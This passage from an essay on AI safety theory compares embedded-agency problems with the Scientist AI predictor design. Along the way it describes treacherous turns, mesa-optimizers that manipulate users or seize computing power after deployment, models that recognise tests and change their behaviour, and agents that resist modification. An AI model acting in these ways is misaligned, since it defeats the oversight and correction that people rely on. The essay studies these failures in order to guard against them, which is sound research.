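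But stability doesn't determine the answer when several answers are stable. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example in which the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining from anywhere between 0.1 and 0.6 leads to 0.1, and from anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 to 0.9. They regard this dependence on the starting point as a safety advantage, since nothing optimizes the choice of answer for a goal. It also means that whether the bank suffers a run may depend on how the model happened to be initialized.

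### Leaving the choice to the scaffold

Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which can query the predictor for the probability of a run given do(*Q̃* = *q*) for each candidate value of *q*. The answers give the predictor's estimate of *r*(*q*). Each query specifies the announcement, so it has a single right answer under the posterior. The predictor therefore never has to choose what to announce, and its training target is well defined even where several forecasts would come true.

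The scaffold then searches for values of *q* that match the predictor's answer. If several match, it uses its audited criteria to choose among them. In the case of the panicking depositors, a rule that minimized the risk of a run would select 0.05. If no value matches, the scaffold may choose the one with the smallest gap between *q* and the predictor's answer.

This last option can give poor results. When the central bank guarantees deposits at 0.5, the smallest gap is at *q* = 0.5, where the true chance of a run is 0.1. The guardrail wouldn't block this forecast, because announcing it triggers the guarantee and makes a run less likely than staying silent would. The system would then release a forecast that was wrong by 40 percentage points. Someone who thought only about harm might approve, but the system's probabilities would no longer be honest. Refusing to answer would be more honest,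 and the design allows it.

The design moves the choice between futures from the predictor to the scaffold, so whoever writes the scaffold's criteria influences what happens. The advantage is that people can read, test and object to a written criterion, which is much harder to do with a preference hidden in a trained network.

The criterion is easy to write for a bank run, which hardly anybody wants. Suppose instead that forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 for one candidate's chance of winning an election would each be accurate if released. The aim of preventing harm doesn't determine which to release. Always releasing the lower number would favour whichever candidate the question wasn't about. Choosing at random would treat the candidates equally but let chance influence the election, and releasing neither forecast may influence it too. The people responsible for the scaffold face an ordinary decision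 problem, which they have to solve using their own values.

### The five-and-ten problem

To find the self-consistent answers, the scaffold has to run queries about announcements it won't make. Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar difficulty, the *five-and-ten problem*. An agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10. If it knows it will take the $5, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0.

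In a version based on logic, the agent searches for a proof that one choice would earn more than the other. It can find a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The proof exists because of Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove that a proof of *P* would imply *P*, it can prove *P*. An agent that searches this way for long enough therefore always takes the $5, so thinking for longer doesn't correct the mistake.

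For a forecaster, the 0/0 matters when the scaffold queries the predictor about other announcements. If the predictor assigns probability 1 to an announcement of 0.05, the scaffold can't find out by conditioning that 0.9 is also self-consistent. The intervention do(*Q̃* = 0.9) solves this because it doesn't divide by the probability of the announcement. Distinguishing *Q* from *Q̃* also helps, because the predictor then only has to model the scaffold releasing a different number, which is physically possible, rather than its own calculation having a different result, which may be logically impossible.

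A well-defined answer may still be unreasonable. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent concludes that going right would be disastrous, because going right would mean it was insane. Similarly, if a forecasting system announced 0.9 only after somebody hacked it, conditioning on that announcement would mix the effects of the forecast with those of the hack. Bengio and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring an intervention to leave the predictor's beliefs about the past unchanged.

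They can't so easily avoid mistakes about *r*. Suppose the depositors panic only when the forecast is 0.3 or higher, but the predictor wrongly predicts that they would panic at any forecast, so that *r*(*q*) is always 0.9. The scaffold finds only one self-consistent answer, 0.9, and announces it. Runs then follow about 90% of the time, as predicted. The mistake is about low forecasts, which the system never announces, so its record never exposes the mistake. Like the agent that takes the $5, the system never corrects its false prediction about the option it rejects, but here the error doesn't involve Löb's theorem or require the predictor to have a goal.

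Demski and Garrabrant discuss occasionally taking each option at random as a remedy, but they point out that people may respond differently to an exception than to a regular practice. In their example, a candidate for a security guard job has an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare random theft but would never hire a habitual thief. Depositors might likewise ignore one strange forecast but respond to a change in how the system usually forecasts, and an experiment with high forecasts could ruin a bank. To get evidence more safely, Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. Whether those results carry over to frightened depositors is an empirical question.

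### Two copies of one forecaster

Interventions cause a different difficulty when several copies of a forecaster are in use. Suppose two newspapers run identical copies, and the depositors respond to the average of the published forecasts:

$$r=0.05+0.6\cdot\frac{q_1+q_2}{2}.$$

Suppose each copy treats its own answer as an intervention and holds the other's at 0.05. It then solves *q* = 0.05 + 0.3(*q* + 0.05), which gives about 0.093. But the other copy does the same calculation and also announces 0.093, so the true chance of a run is about 0.106. If both copies give the same answer, only 0.125 is correct.

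In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, the corresponding problem for agents, an agent and its copy each decide whether to cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether the agent should act as though its decision steers both of them. Decision theorists disagree, and they can't settle this by checking results, because they disagree about which results to credit to the decision. The forecasters' version is easier because an answer is right if it matches the true chance of a run after both newspapers have published. We can therefore choose 0.125 for its accuracy, without any theory of rational choice.

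It is less clear how a forecaster should reach that answer. If it treats its own answer as evidence about its copy's answer, as the agents of Meulemans and colleagues do, it gets 0.125 directly. But conditioning on one's own answer led to 0/0 in the five-and-ten problem. Intervening on the rule that both copies follow, instead of on one copy's output, handles both cases. The forecaster then has to know which other systems follow the same rule. It also has to decide what to assume about systems that are similar but not identical, a question Demski and Garrabrant leave open for agents too.

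The Scientist AI notation partly deals with exact copies. The variable for a released answer specifies the question, its context and the number of training records. Two copies of one version that receive exactly the same query therefore share a variable, and an intervention changes both answers. If one newspaper asks about "a run on the bank" and the other about "mass withdrawals", the model has two variables. Bengio and colleagues define the guardrail's comparison so that intervening on one query leaves the rule for answering every other query unchanged. The copy that receives the other wording would then stay fixed, as in the calculation that gave 0.093. A scaffold could avoid this error by intervening on both variables together, if it detected that the two questions meant the same thing.

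### Forecasts for actions nobody takes

A forecaster can sometimes avoid self-reference by predicting what would happen under each possible decision. If a forecast affects patients only through the hospital's decision about extra care, the forecaster can give one probability of death with the care and another without it. Announcing these probabilities doesn't make either false, since each already assumes a decision.

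But the hospital will use the two forecasts to decide, and it can check only the one for the treatment it gives. Hudson shows how this rewards dishonesty. An honest forecaster gives a 90% chance of death without the care and 20% with it. The hospital gives the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the forecaster falsely claims that 95% would die with the care, the hospital withholds it and never tests the claim, and the expected error is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this kind of problem for a single forecaster if the decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

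Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and scores each against the others. With two, each one's payoff is the other's squared error minus its own, on the action the hospital takes. The hospital uses the more favourable forecast for each action, then picks the action that looks best. If one forecaster claims 95% for the extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the hospital gives the care, and the liar's expected loss is (0.95 − 0.2)² ≈ 0.56. If both claim 95%, the hospital withholds the care and both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by telling the truth. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable outcome, because that helps both forecasters equally.

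Hudson proves that in every equilibrium of this game the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. A forecaster gains nothing by lying about the other actions, but may also lose nothing. In the hospital example, both forecasters could say 95% instead of 90% for patients who don't get the care without changing either one's payoff. A decision-maker can reward honesty about every action by always choosing one on which the forecasters disagree, but small errors would then make the choice more or less random. It can also randomize among the actions it is willing to take, which rewards honesty about all of those. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

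Hudson also tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. Without competition, models learned to influence the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts became less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker did worse. Models trained to compete were more accurate overall. In a further test, competition between two slightly different predictions from one model removed the manipulation faster than taking away the reward for it.

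Bengio and colleagues couldn't train their predictor in this way, because the method scores forecasters on outcomes that their own forecasts helped to bring about. They also have less need of it, since a predictor trained on fixed records can't raise its score by misleading the hospital. But if those records contain few patients like this one who received extra care, even an honest predictor may be badly wrong about what the care would do, and the hospital's decision may prevent anyone from discovering the error.

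### Problems that need stakes

The rest of the original decision-theory list depends on goals much more directly. In the card game, Alice may show Bob her card. Whatever the card is, she pays *p*² dollars, where *p* is the probability Bob assigns to its being High. If she draws a Low card, showing it reduces her payment to zero. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High, so she will pay $1 whenever she draws a High card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob assigns a probability of 1/2 each time and she pays 25 cents. Demski and Garrabrant use the game to motivate *updateless decision theory*, under which she would keep the card hidden.

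Without Alice's payments, she has no reason to prefer one policy to another, so the problem disappears. Bob still has to work out what hiding the card implies about its value, but that is ordinary inference about somebody else's policy and doesn't require him to commit to anything.

Extortion and bargaining also require that somebody has something to gain or lose. A blackmailer can't influence a predictor by threatening to shut it down if it has no preference about what happens. Two such predictors have nothing to bargain over, though their owners may.

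The complete system is more exposed, because the guardrail withholds answers that would raise the risk of harm. Suppose a bank's owner credibly threatens to cause the harmful event *H* if the system publishes an unfavourable forecast. If the threat raises the predicted probability of *H* from 1% to 5%, the log-odds rise by about 1.65, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1 withholds the forecast. The owner has then extorted a system whose predictor has no goals. Refusals can also reveal information, as hidden cards do. If the system refuses to answer only about fragile banks, depositors will learn to treat a refusal as a warning. The people who write the scaffold's rules would have to decide in advance how it should respond to threats and when it should stay silent, and updateless reasoning may well help them.

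## Robust delegation: trust between versions, and pointing at the truth

The scaffold's rules will outlast any single predictor, because developers will keep training new versions with more records and computing power. An agent that hands over to a more capable successor faces the problem of robust delegation, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to royal succession. They argue that building a successor isn't deeply different from staying the same over time, since an embedded agent's future self is also part of its environment.

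The Scientist AI predictor has no goals to pass on, and engineers build its successors. But delegation also involves belief, because anyone who relies on a more capable successor accepts conclusions they can't check. That part of the problem should remain even without a goal.

### Trusting a better-informed version

A driver visiting a new city plans her route but not every step, and trusts her later self to work out the rest. In Vingean reflection, an agent trusts its future self to pursue its goals in ways it can't yet predict. Without the goal, this becomes trust that a later version's probabilities will be more accurate, whatever they turn out to be. For a predictor, such trust is a matter of arithmetic. It trusts a later version about a statement *A* if, for every *p*,

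$$P_{\text{now}}\big(A \mid P_{\text{later}}(A)=p\big)=p.$$

In words, my probability for *A*, given that my better-informed successor's probability is *p*, is *p*. Philosophers call this the reflection principle.

If the later version differs only in having more evidence, the principle follows from Bayes' law. Suppose the coin is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. A toss has a 3/4 chance of coming up heads, which would raise the probability that the coin is two-headed to 2/3, while tails would reduce it to zero. Someone told only that the later probability will be 2/3 can infer that the toss comes up heads, and should adopt 2/3 at once. The later probabilities average 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the current probability, so the expected change is zero. The principle doesn't apply to a later version trained on falsified records, because that version isn't better informed.

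Trust in a version that has the same records and a larger computer is harder to justify. In Bayesian theory the two versions have the same posterior, because the theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything its beliefs imply. Demski and Garrabrant raise this difficulty for agents. An agent with such knowledge could work out its future self's actions in advance, so it would not need to trust its future self.

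The Scientist AI language can at least express the harder case. Bengio and colleagues treat "the exact posterior probability of *y* is below 0.2" as a definite mathematical claim about the prior and the data, and the predictor can give a probability for it. If the predictor gives 0.1 and 0.5 each a 50% chance of being the exact posterior, the reflection principle implies that it should answer 0.3 when asked about *y* itself. It would then be deferring to an ideal version of itself whose answer it can't compute.

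### The Löbian obstacle

The best-known difficulty with such trust comes from logic. Suppose a reasoner accepts a successor's conclusions only if it can prove they will be true, and both use the same formal system. It then needs a proof of "if the successor proves *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P*, including 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, which also produced the false proof in the five-and-ten problem, a system that could prove this about 0 = 1 could also prove 0 = 1. A consistent reasoner therefore can't endorse everything its successor proves. It could endorse a successor that used a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

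LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines this *Löbian obstacle* as the inability to prove that a later agent's conclusions will be true. The definition includes no goal, so a program that only proved theorems would face the same obstacle. Researchers first studied it in agents that had to prove that their actions met some criterion, but the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't depend on that criterion.

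A predictor can avoid the obstacle because it doesn't have to prove that its successor is right. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, though he didn't show that such agents would trust their successors. The paper sketches results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility, and a predictor needs only the part of those results that concerns belief.

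Logical induction supplies a version of that part. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. A theorem prover slowly settles which sentences are true. The market is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable market of this kind exists for any theorem prover. Its prices have to reflect every pattern that an efficient trader could exploit. For example, if there is no efficient way to guess a distant digit of π, the market comes to assign a probability of about 10% to that digit being 7.

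Self-trust follows from the same condition, and the theorem that shows this doesn't refer to the inductor's goals. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full-length paper, proves roughly that a logical inductor gives a sentence a probability of at least 95%, conditional on its own later probability for that sentence being above 95%, even if it now considers the sentence unlikely. If the conditional probability were only 30%, a trader could keep buying conditional bets at that price and selling them at the higher one.

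The theorem has an exception for sentences about the inductor's own later beliefs. Let φ be the sentence "My later probability for φ will be below 0.5." If the later probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so an inductor given that exact value assigns φ a very low probability. If it is given only that the later probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns φ a probability of roughly 0.5. The reflection principle therefore holds if the inductor is given its later beliefs only to limited precision.

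Ordinary questions can behave like φ when people respond to the answers. In the central bank example, the bank guarantees deposits when the forecast is 0.5, so the probability of a run is 0.1 given that a later version releases 0.5, however accurate that version generally is. A predictor should therefore defer to a later version's internal estimate, or defer only on questions whose outcomes the released answer doesn't affect.

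These results are encouraging but cover a narrow case. They concern the long run, so they don't determine how much an inductor trusts itself on a given day. They also apply to one algorithm that keeps running, whereas a retrained neural network may differ from its predecessor in design as well as data. Bengio and colleagues assume that training brings their predictor close to the exact posterior, and one version's trust in another would depend on that assumption.

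The opposite mistake is to trust a successor without reason. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent has to press a button at some point. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's self will press the button, so it doesn't press it that day, and it never presses it at all. A predictor has no task to put off, so this paradox doesn't apply to it.

### Who applies the pressure in Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law applies only when somebody optimizes for a measure. A predictor doesn't optimize for its own answers, but the people who read them often do. Suppose farmers ask for the expected yields of ten seed varieties and plant whichever has the highest estimate. All ten would yield the same, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 tonne per hectare. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten will be too high by an average of about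 1.54 tonnes per hectare. With a hundred varieties, it will be too high by about 2.5. So the farmers will be disappointed even though the predictor never favoured any variety.

Demski and Garrabrant call this *regressional Goodhart* and note that a Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment. A Bayes estimate is the average true value given all the evidence, including how much varieties usually differ. If the ten varieties are known to be the same, they all get the same estimate. If true yields also vary with a standard deviation of 1, the highest raw estimate is about 2.18 above the general average, and that variety's true yield is about 1.09 above it. The Bayes estimate halves each raw deviation, giving 1.09. The correction works because the farmers choose using only evidence already included in the estimates.

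Sometimes it also improves the choice. In an example from MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, true values have a standard deviation of 1, and each measurement is off by exactly 10, upward or downward with equal probability. An option measured at 11 then almost certainly has a true value of 1, and one measured at −8 almost certainly has a true value of 2, so choosing the highest measurement picks the worse option.

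The remedy requires a correct prior and an exact calculation, so it depends on realizability. If the predictor's prior gave the varieties a standard deviation of 1 when they were in fact identical, it would still overrate the best-looking one by about 0.77. Approximation errors have the same effect. A scaffold that searched a thousand plans for the one with the lowest predicted harm would tend to pick a plan whose harm the predictor had underestimated, so it needs a larger safety margin the more plans it compares.

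The other three forms of Goodhart's law also depend on what people do with the answers. In *extremal Goodhart*, strong selection leads to cases unlike any in the records, such as a bridge design chosen from millions for its very low estimated risk. In *causal Goodhart*, people act on a correlation as though it were a cause. A user of the Scientist AI predictor could avoid this by asking what would happen under an intervention. In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone manipulates the measure, as a company might by publishing claims for the predictor to read.

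People can also select less aggressively by using a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction *f* of a trusted set of options. If the estimates for the whole set are too high by at most *c* on average, the estimate for the chosen option is too high by at most *c*/*f* on average. With *c* = 0.01 and *f* = 10%, the limit is 0.1. Demski and Garrabrant ask where the trusted set and the value of *c* would come from. The person choosing has to answer those questions whether or not the system that supplied the estimates has a goal.

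### Making answers refer to the truth

An agent that serves people has to learn what they want. If its designers tell it to maximize the output of a reward button, it has reason to seize the button. If they tell it to satisfy people's preferences, it might give people a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant therefore look for a stable way to point an agent at what people value without encouraging it to tamper with what it is pointed at.

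A predictor's answers need to refer to what is true. Most of its records contain only what people have said, so it might learn to answer "Is this product safe?" with what people would say about the product. This is a danger even though training on fixed records doesn't reward the predictor for changing what anybody says.

Marking most records as communication acts wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because outside science few records directly report facts. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the truth of a claim as a hidden variable. Whenever a query involves someone asserting *x*, the Explainer must include "*x* is true" among the possible explanations. The predictor must then assign this statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement helps explain who said what. Suppose a company calls its products safe 95% of the time when they are safe and 60% of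 the time when they aren't, while an independent laboratory calls them safe 90% of the time when they are and 10% of the time when they aren't. Starting from even odds, the company's statement would raise the probability of safety to about 61%, and the laboratory's would raise it to 90%. A predictor that only imitated statements wouldn't have to work out either probability.

The hidden variable can still acquire the wrong meaning. Suppose a water company's sensor jams, and inspectors who rely on it report that contaminated water is clean. A neural network might detect the contamination from hospital records. Its answer to "Is the water clean?" could depend on the state of the water or on what the inspectors would conclude. The two answers agree whenever the inspectors are right, so most records can't distinguish them. Getting a network to report what it has inferred is the problem of *eliciting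 latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in 2021.

Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to adopt the literal reading, just as they expect it to interpret a word like "death" correctly, because the ordinary meaning explains a broad range of evidence most simply. Records in which a later measurement contradicted the inspectors also support this reading. The argument is weaker for questions whose answers people have never been able to check, which are the questions where a very capable predictor would be most useful. Bengio and colleagues present the key premises as assumptions to test, for example by comparing the system's answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether somebody would make it.

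Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved". The Explainer can reveal only what the system can put into words, and the network may contain information that never appears in a statement. Their standard of caution doesn't rule this out, since it counts only unwarranted confidence as a failure. A network that had detected the contamination but gave the water a 50% chance of being clean would meet that standard. They argue that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution. Even if that is right, users might still not learn what the system had worked out.

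The human user still faces the original delegation problem, including *informed oversight*, which means judging work by a more capable system. Users have goals, and they have to decide which questions to ask and whether to rely on answers they can't check. The Explainer's statements may help, because a person can examine them one at a time. Designers also face part of the value learning problem when they describe the harmful event *H* for the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues remark that a description of harm that could withstand optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They don't need a perfect description, because *H* affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system.

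### Correction and later training data

A *corrigible* system allows people to modify it. Agents tend not to be corrigible, because an agent with a goal can usually expect that a modified version of itself would do less to achieve that goal. A predictor that doesn't prefer one outcome to another has no such reason to resist modification. If engineers ask it what would happen if they replaced it, it estimates the probabilities as it would for any other question. This holds only if training has left the predictor without goals. Even then, people may not notice what needs correcting. For example, a predictor that overestimates its own accuracy may lead engineers not to check it, even though it has no preference for surviving.

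A predictor's answers can also enter its successors' training data. Scientist AI has a rule that released answers can't have caused the training records, but this protects only the current run. If the first version's records end in June and the second version's end in December, the first version's answers may have influenced any of the records added in between. In their introduction, Bengio and colleagues rule out any loop in which the outcomes of deployment affect how future predictors are selected. The formal rules are narrower. They stop developers from choosing a predictor for its effects, but those effects can still change the evidence the next predictor learns from.

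The simplest way for this to go wrong is double counting. Suppose the first version starts from even odds on a rumour about a medicine, and its evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5, giving a probability of 0.6. Ten journalists then repeat its conclusion without citing it. The second version has all the original evidence and the ten articles. The articles add no new evidence, so its answer should still be 0.6. If it treats each article as independent evidence of the same strength, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 eleven times and reaches about 0.99.

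Accurate records can also reflect an earlier system's choices. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, the scaffold selects one, perhaps because it carries the least risk of harm. The later records of what followed are accurate, but selection for consequences has shaped the next version's data, although neither training run rewarded it. Bengio and colleagues require the dataset to be a neutral source of evidence, and developers would have to check that again each time they enlarged it.

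An agent could deliberately exploit this channel by giving answers that made its successors share its goals. A predictor without goals has no reason to do this, but its answers still influence the data. Developers could keep a record of every released answer and include it in the next dataset. The Scientist AI language already distinguishes the answers of different versions, so a causal model could represent the first version's answer as the common source of the ten articles. The predictor would still have to recognize the connection from the articles, which don't mention the forecast.

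## Subsystem alignment: goals that arise inside a predictor

A predictor without goals has no reason to manipulate its successors, but training might not produce such a predictor. An agent can appear in a system even if nobody intended to build one. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of evolution, which had no goals but produced organisms that do. Some of those organisms now understand evolution and sometimes manipulate it.

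Demski and Garrabrant give three reasons why the parts of a system might work against each other. A system may split its task into subgoals, and it may fail to convey the overall goal to the part that handles a subgoal. Both reasons assume that the system has a goal. The third is search, which may select an agent because an agent can do well on whatever test the search applies. Accuracy on fixed records is such a test, so this problem applies to predictors without rewording. The original list includes it under the name "benign induction".

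The agent might be part of a hypothesis that the predictor considers, in which case even exact Bayesian reasoning would give it influence. Or it might be part of the trained network, which only approximates that reasoning.

### Agents among the hypotheses

In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, may be malign. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) expanded the argument with more examples. Christiano imagined people who connect a camera to an AI, condition the prior on the camera's output, and use the predictions to make economically important decisions.

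The mixture contains every program that reproduces the camera's output so far. One of them computes the physics of our universe and outputs what the camera records. But the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalize programs for running a long time, so another program might compute a different universe with simple laws, where life evolves and a civilization gains enormous computing power. Its inhabitants realize that people elsewhere may base decisions on the Solomonoff prior. They simulate such people and arrange for the program's output to match a camera in one of the simulations. While the output stays correct, the program keeps its weight. At an important moment, the inhabitants change the output to influence a decision. The civilization doesn't have to exist anywhere, as long as the program would compute it.

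This matters only if the second program has a substantial share of the weight. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) compares what the two programs have to specify. The table uses invented lengths, in bits.

| What the program specifies | Ordinary program | Program with the other civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Physics of our universe | 500 | 500 |
| Physics of the other universe | 0 | 80 |
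| Which camera | 120 | 30 |
| When the interference starts | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 620 | 625 |

The ordinary program needs 120 bits to pick out this camera from everywhere else the data could come from, including dust clouds and the insides of stars. The second program needs only 30, because the civilization simulates only places where somebody makes decisions. The second program is still 5 bits longer overall, so it has 1/32 of the ordinary program's weight. If the other universe's physics took 70 bits instead of 80, the second program would have 32 times the ordinary program's weight. Nobody knows the real lengths, and Wyeth considers it unclear which program would be shorter.

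Wyeth had previously rejected the argument because, if correct reasoning gave a high probability to our being in somebody's simulation, we should take that possibility seriously too, and the prior wouldn't be making a mistake. He partly changed his mind because Solomonoff's predictor does make a mistake. It doesn't account for the fact that it must be running on a computer somewhere in the world, so it treats the camera's connection to a predictor as a coincidence. A prior that allowed for this would let the ordinary program specify the camera in 30 bits as well. Its total would fall to 530, and the odds against the other civilization would be 2⁹⁵ to 1. On this account, the prior is vulnerable because it is dualistic, whether or not the predictor has a goal.

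### Objections to the malign prior

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises the objection that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior exactly, so it is hard to see how a civilization inside a program could simulate people who use it. A reply to that post is that the civilization needs only a more efficient way to predict the same data, and that algorithms for the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency. This reply is plausible for approximations to the prior, which are all anyone could build.

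Each important moment that passes without interference also rules out some versions of the civilization hypothesis. Few moments can have short descriptions (at most about a million can have descriptions shorter than 20 bits, for example), and interference at moments that take longer to describe has a lower prior probability. The danger should therefore eventually fade, but Wyeth expects this to happen slowly enough that the hypothesis could influence predictions for many years.

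In the comments on Wyeth's post, one reader raised a further objection, that the predictions can be trusted because the predictor's total loss is guaranteed to exceed that of its best hypothesis by no more than a fixed number of bits. Another replied that an agent could stay within the limit and save its false predictions for when they would be most useful. The reply seems right. If the ordinary program is 620 bits long, the guarantee permits 31 disastrous predictions that each add 20 bits of loss. A single program that makes a definite false prediction loses all its weight once the truth is known, but that may be too late. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes people who ask a predictor what somebody will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room. They would act on the answer a year before they could check it.

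Wyeth guesses that the Solomonoff prior isn't malign in practice, because the argument requires a lot of the other civilization. For the Scientist AI design, Bengio and colleagues instead point out that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being an agent itself. If such a model came to dominate the posterior, people could discover it by asking the predictor to explain its data, and the guardrail would account for the harm the malicious agent was expected to cause.

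This answer works for a fraudster whose crimes are among the events the predictor forecasts, but less well for a civilization that controls a simulation. A predictor that believed the simulation hypothesis would forecast whatever the civilization was going to display next, which might be harmless. The guardrail would then estimate a low risk even if releasing the answer caused harm in the real world. Asking for explanations would still help, provided the Explainer proposed the simulation as a possibility. The design may also be less vulnerable to begin with, because its records include their sources and dates, and an ordinary explanation may not need many extra bits to locate them.

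### A planner found by training

A mesa-optimizer could appear even if the exact posterior gave no weight to malign hypotheses. Training might find one, the argument goes, because prediction is difficult. To predict a chess grandmaster's next move, a network may have to search for good moves. It also has to choose which parts of its input to examine, which calculations to do and when to stop, and training favours networks that do this well. A general ability to find means to an end would help with all of this. If the end is accurate prediction, a network with that ability might also use new means that became available after deployment, such as giving answers that made people easier to predict or breaking into other computers for more processing power.

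The last step is the weakest, because a method for choosing calculations need not extend to choosing events in the world. A network can search for the grandmaster's best move without preferring that he win, and it can manage its own calculations without having preferences about anything outside the computer.

The mesa-optimizer's objective might not be accuracy. Demski and Garrabrant suggest that it would resemble a good heuristic, which is easier to pursue than the original objective and helps achieve it in the cases the search has checked. For example, a network might come to prefer sources that agree, since such sources are usually right. After deployment, it could satisfy that preference by giving answers that lead its sources to repeat one another.

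Training on fixed records never rewards a network for influencing the world. Defenders of the argument reply that a planner could still arise, because it would predict as well as any other network during training and start influencing the world only afterwards. As critics point out, a network that showed every user a picture of a paperclip after deployment would score equally well in training, but nobody expects one to arise. Matching the training data isn't enough reason to expect a particular kind of network.

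Critics also doubt that gradient descent, the usual training method, would produce a skilled planner. It changes a network in small steps, so an unskilled planner would probably come first. That planner would sometimes mistake training for deployment and give a manipulative answer. If it did this once in 1,000 queries and lost 10 bits each time, its average loss would rise by 0.01 bits, and training would tend to remove the habit. At one mistake per billion queries, the average rise would be 0.00000001 bits, which training might never correct. The objection is therefore strong for early planners and weaker for any that became skilled before training removed them.

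The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between queries, so it couldn't carry a plan from one to the next. But separate runs might still coordinate if each worked out the same plan from the same weights. They might also recognize deployment from the dates in a query. If the records end in June, for example, a question about newspaper reports from August probably comes from a user.

### Why good behaviour so far proves little

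One might hope to rule out a treacherous turn by testing the predictor for long enough. Demski and Garrabrant show how difficult this is with a much simpler problem. Suppose somebody wants a program that prints only 1s, because a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and can watch the program run but can't understand its code. Let *W*ₚ be the time at which program *p* first prints a 0, with *W*ₚ infinite if it never does. Among programs of length *L*, the longest finite waiting time is

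$$BB(L)=\max\{W_p : p \text{ has length } L \text{ and } W_p<\infty\}.$$

This is a form of the *Busy Beaver function*. Once a program of length *L* had printed BB(*L*) 1s, one could be certain that it would never print a 0, but any shorter test might stop just before the first 0.

BB(*L*) eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute. A little extra code can lengthen the wait enormously, since a program that counts to 10 to the power of 10¹⁰ before printing a 0 is only slightly longer than one that counts to 10. If a computable upper limit existed, we could run every program for that long and learn which would ever print a 0, which would solve Turing's halting problem. Averaging over the roughly 2ᴸ programs of length *L* doesn't help, because even if all but the slowest were easy to check, the average test would have to last about BB(*L*)/2ᴸ steps, which also outgrows every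 computable function. Trusting only programs that calculate quickly doesn't help much either, because a slightly longer program can still wait a very long time.

The argument concerns certainty about all future behaviour. A long run of 1s is still good evidence about the next output if nothing about the situation has changed. It is weaker evidence when deployment differs from testing, because a program that could detect the difference might start failing once deployed. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which language models recognized tests and changed their behaviour. Developers therefore need reasons other than its record to trust a predictor, such as an understanding of its code or of the process that produced it.

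### Parts of unequal strength

Demski and Garrabrant also worry about systems whose parts differ too much in ability. They imagine an agent with an epistemic part, which tries to hold accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part, which uses those beliefs to judge its own success. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable, fooling the epistemic part may become easier than doing its job. A design that avoids such failures is *robust to relative scale*. A pure predictor has no instrumental part, so nothing inside it has a reason to deceive its epistemic part.

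The Scientist AI system also has an Explainer, which proposes statements for the predictor to average over. Unless the predictor is perfectly coherent, its answer can depend on which statements the Explainer proposes. For example, it might put the probability of harm at 0.09 when averaging over one set of statements and at 0.02 over another. An Explainer that could predict this difference would in effect choose the answer. Bengio and colleagues reduce the danger by penalizing inconsistency in training and by scoring the Explainer's proposals on how well they help explain the data. Training then doesn't favor statements that lead to 0.02 over those that lead to 0.09, but it could still produce a mesa-optimizer in the Explainer too, and that mesa-optimizer might favor one answer.

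If the scaffold uses an agent to propose plans and the predictor to check them, it recreates the situation that Demski and Garrabrant describe. An agent much more capable than the predictor might search for harmful plans that the predictor predicts are safe. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of scaffolds that contain agents to future work.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Since testing can't rule out a dangerous predictor, Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is unlikely to produce one. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event *H* by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities in this definition. Training involves chance, for instance in the network's initial weights, so each step has a probability distribution over the predictors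 that training might have reached. Bengio and colleagues sort these predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with about the same value of the training objective. Their bound is

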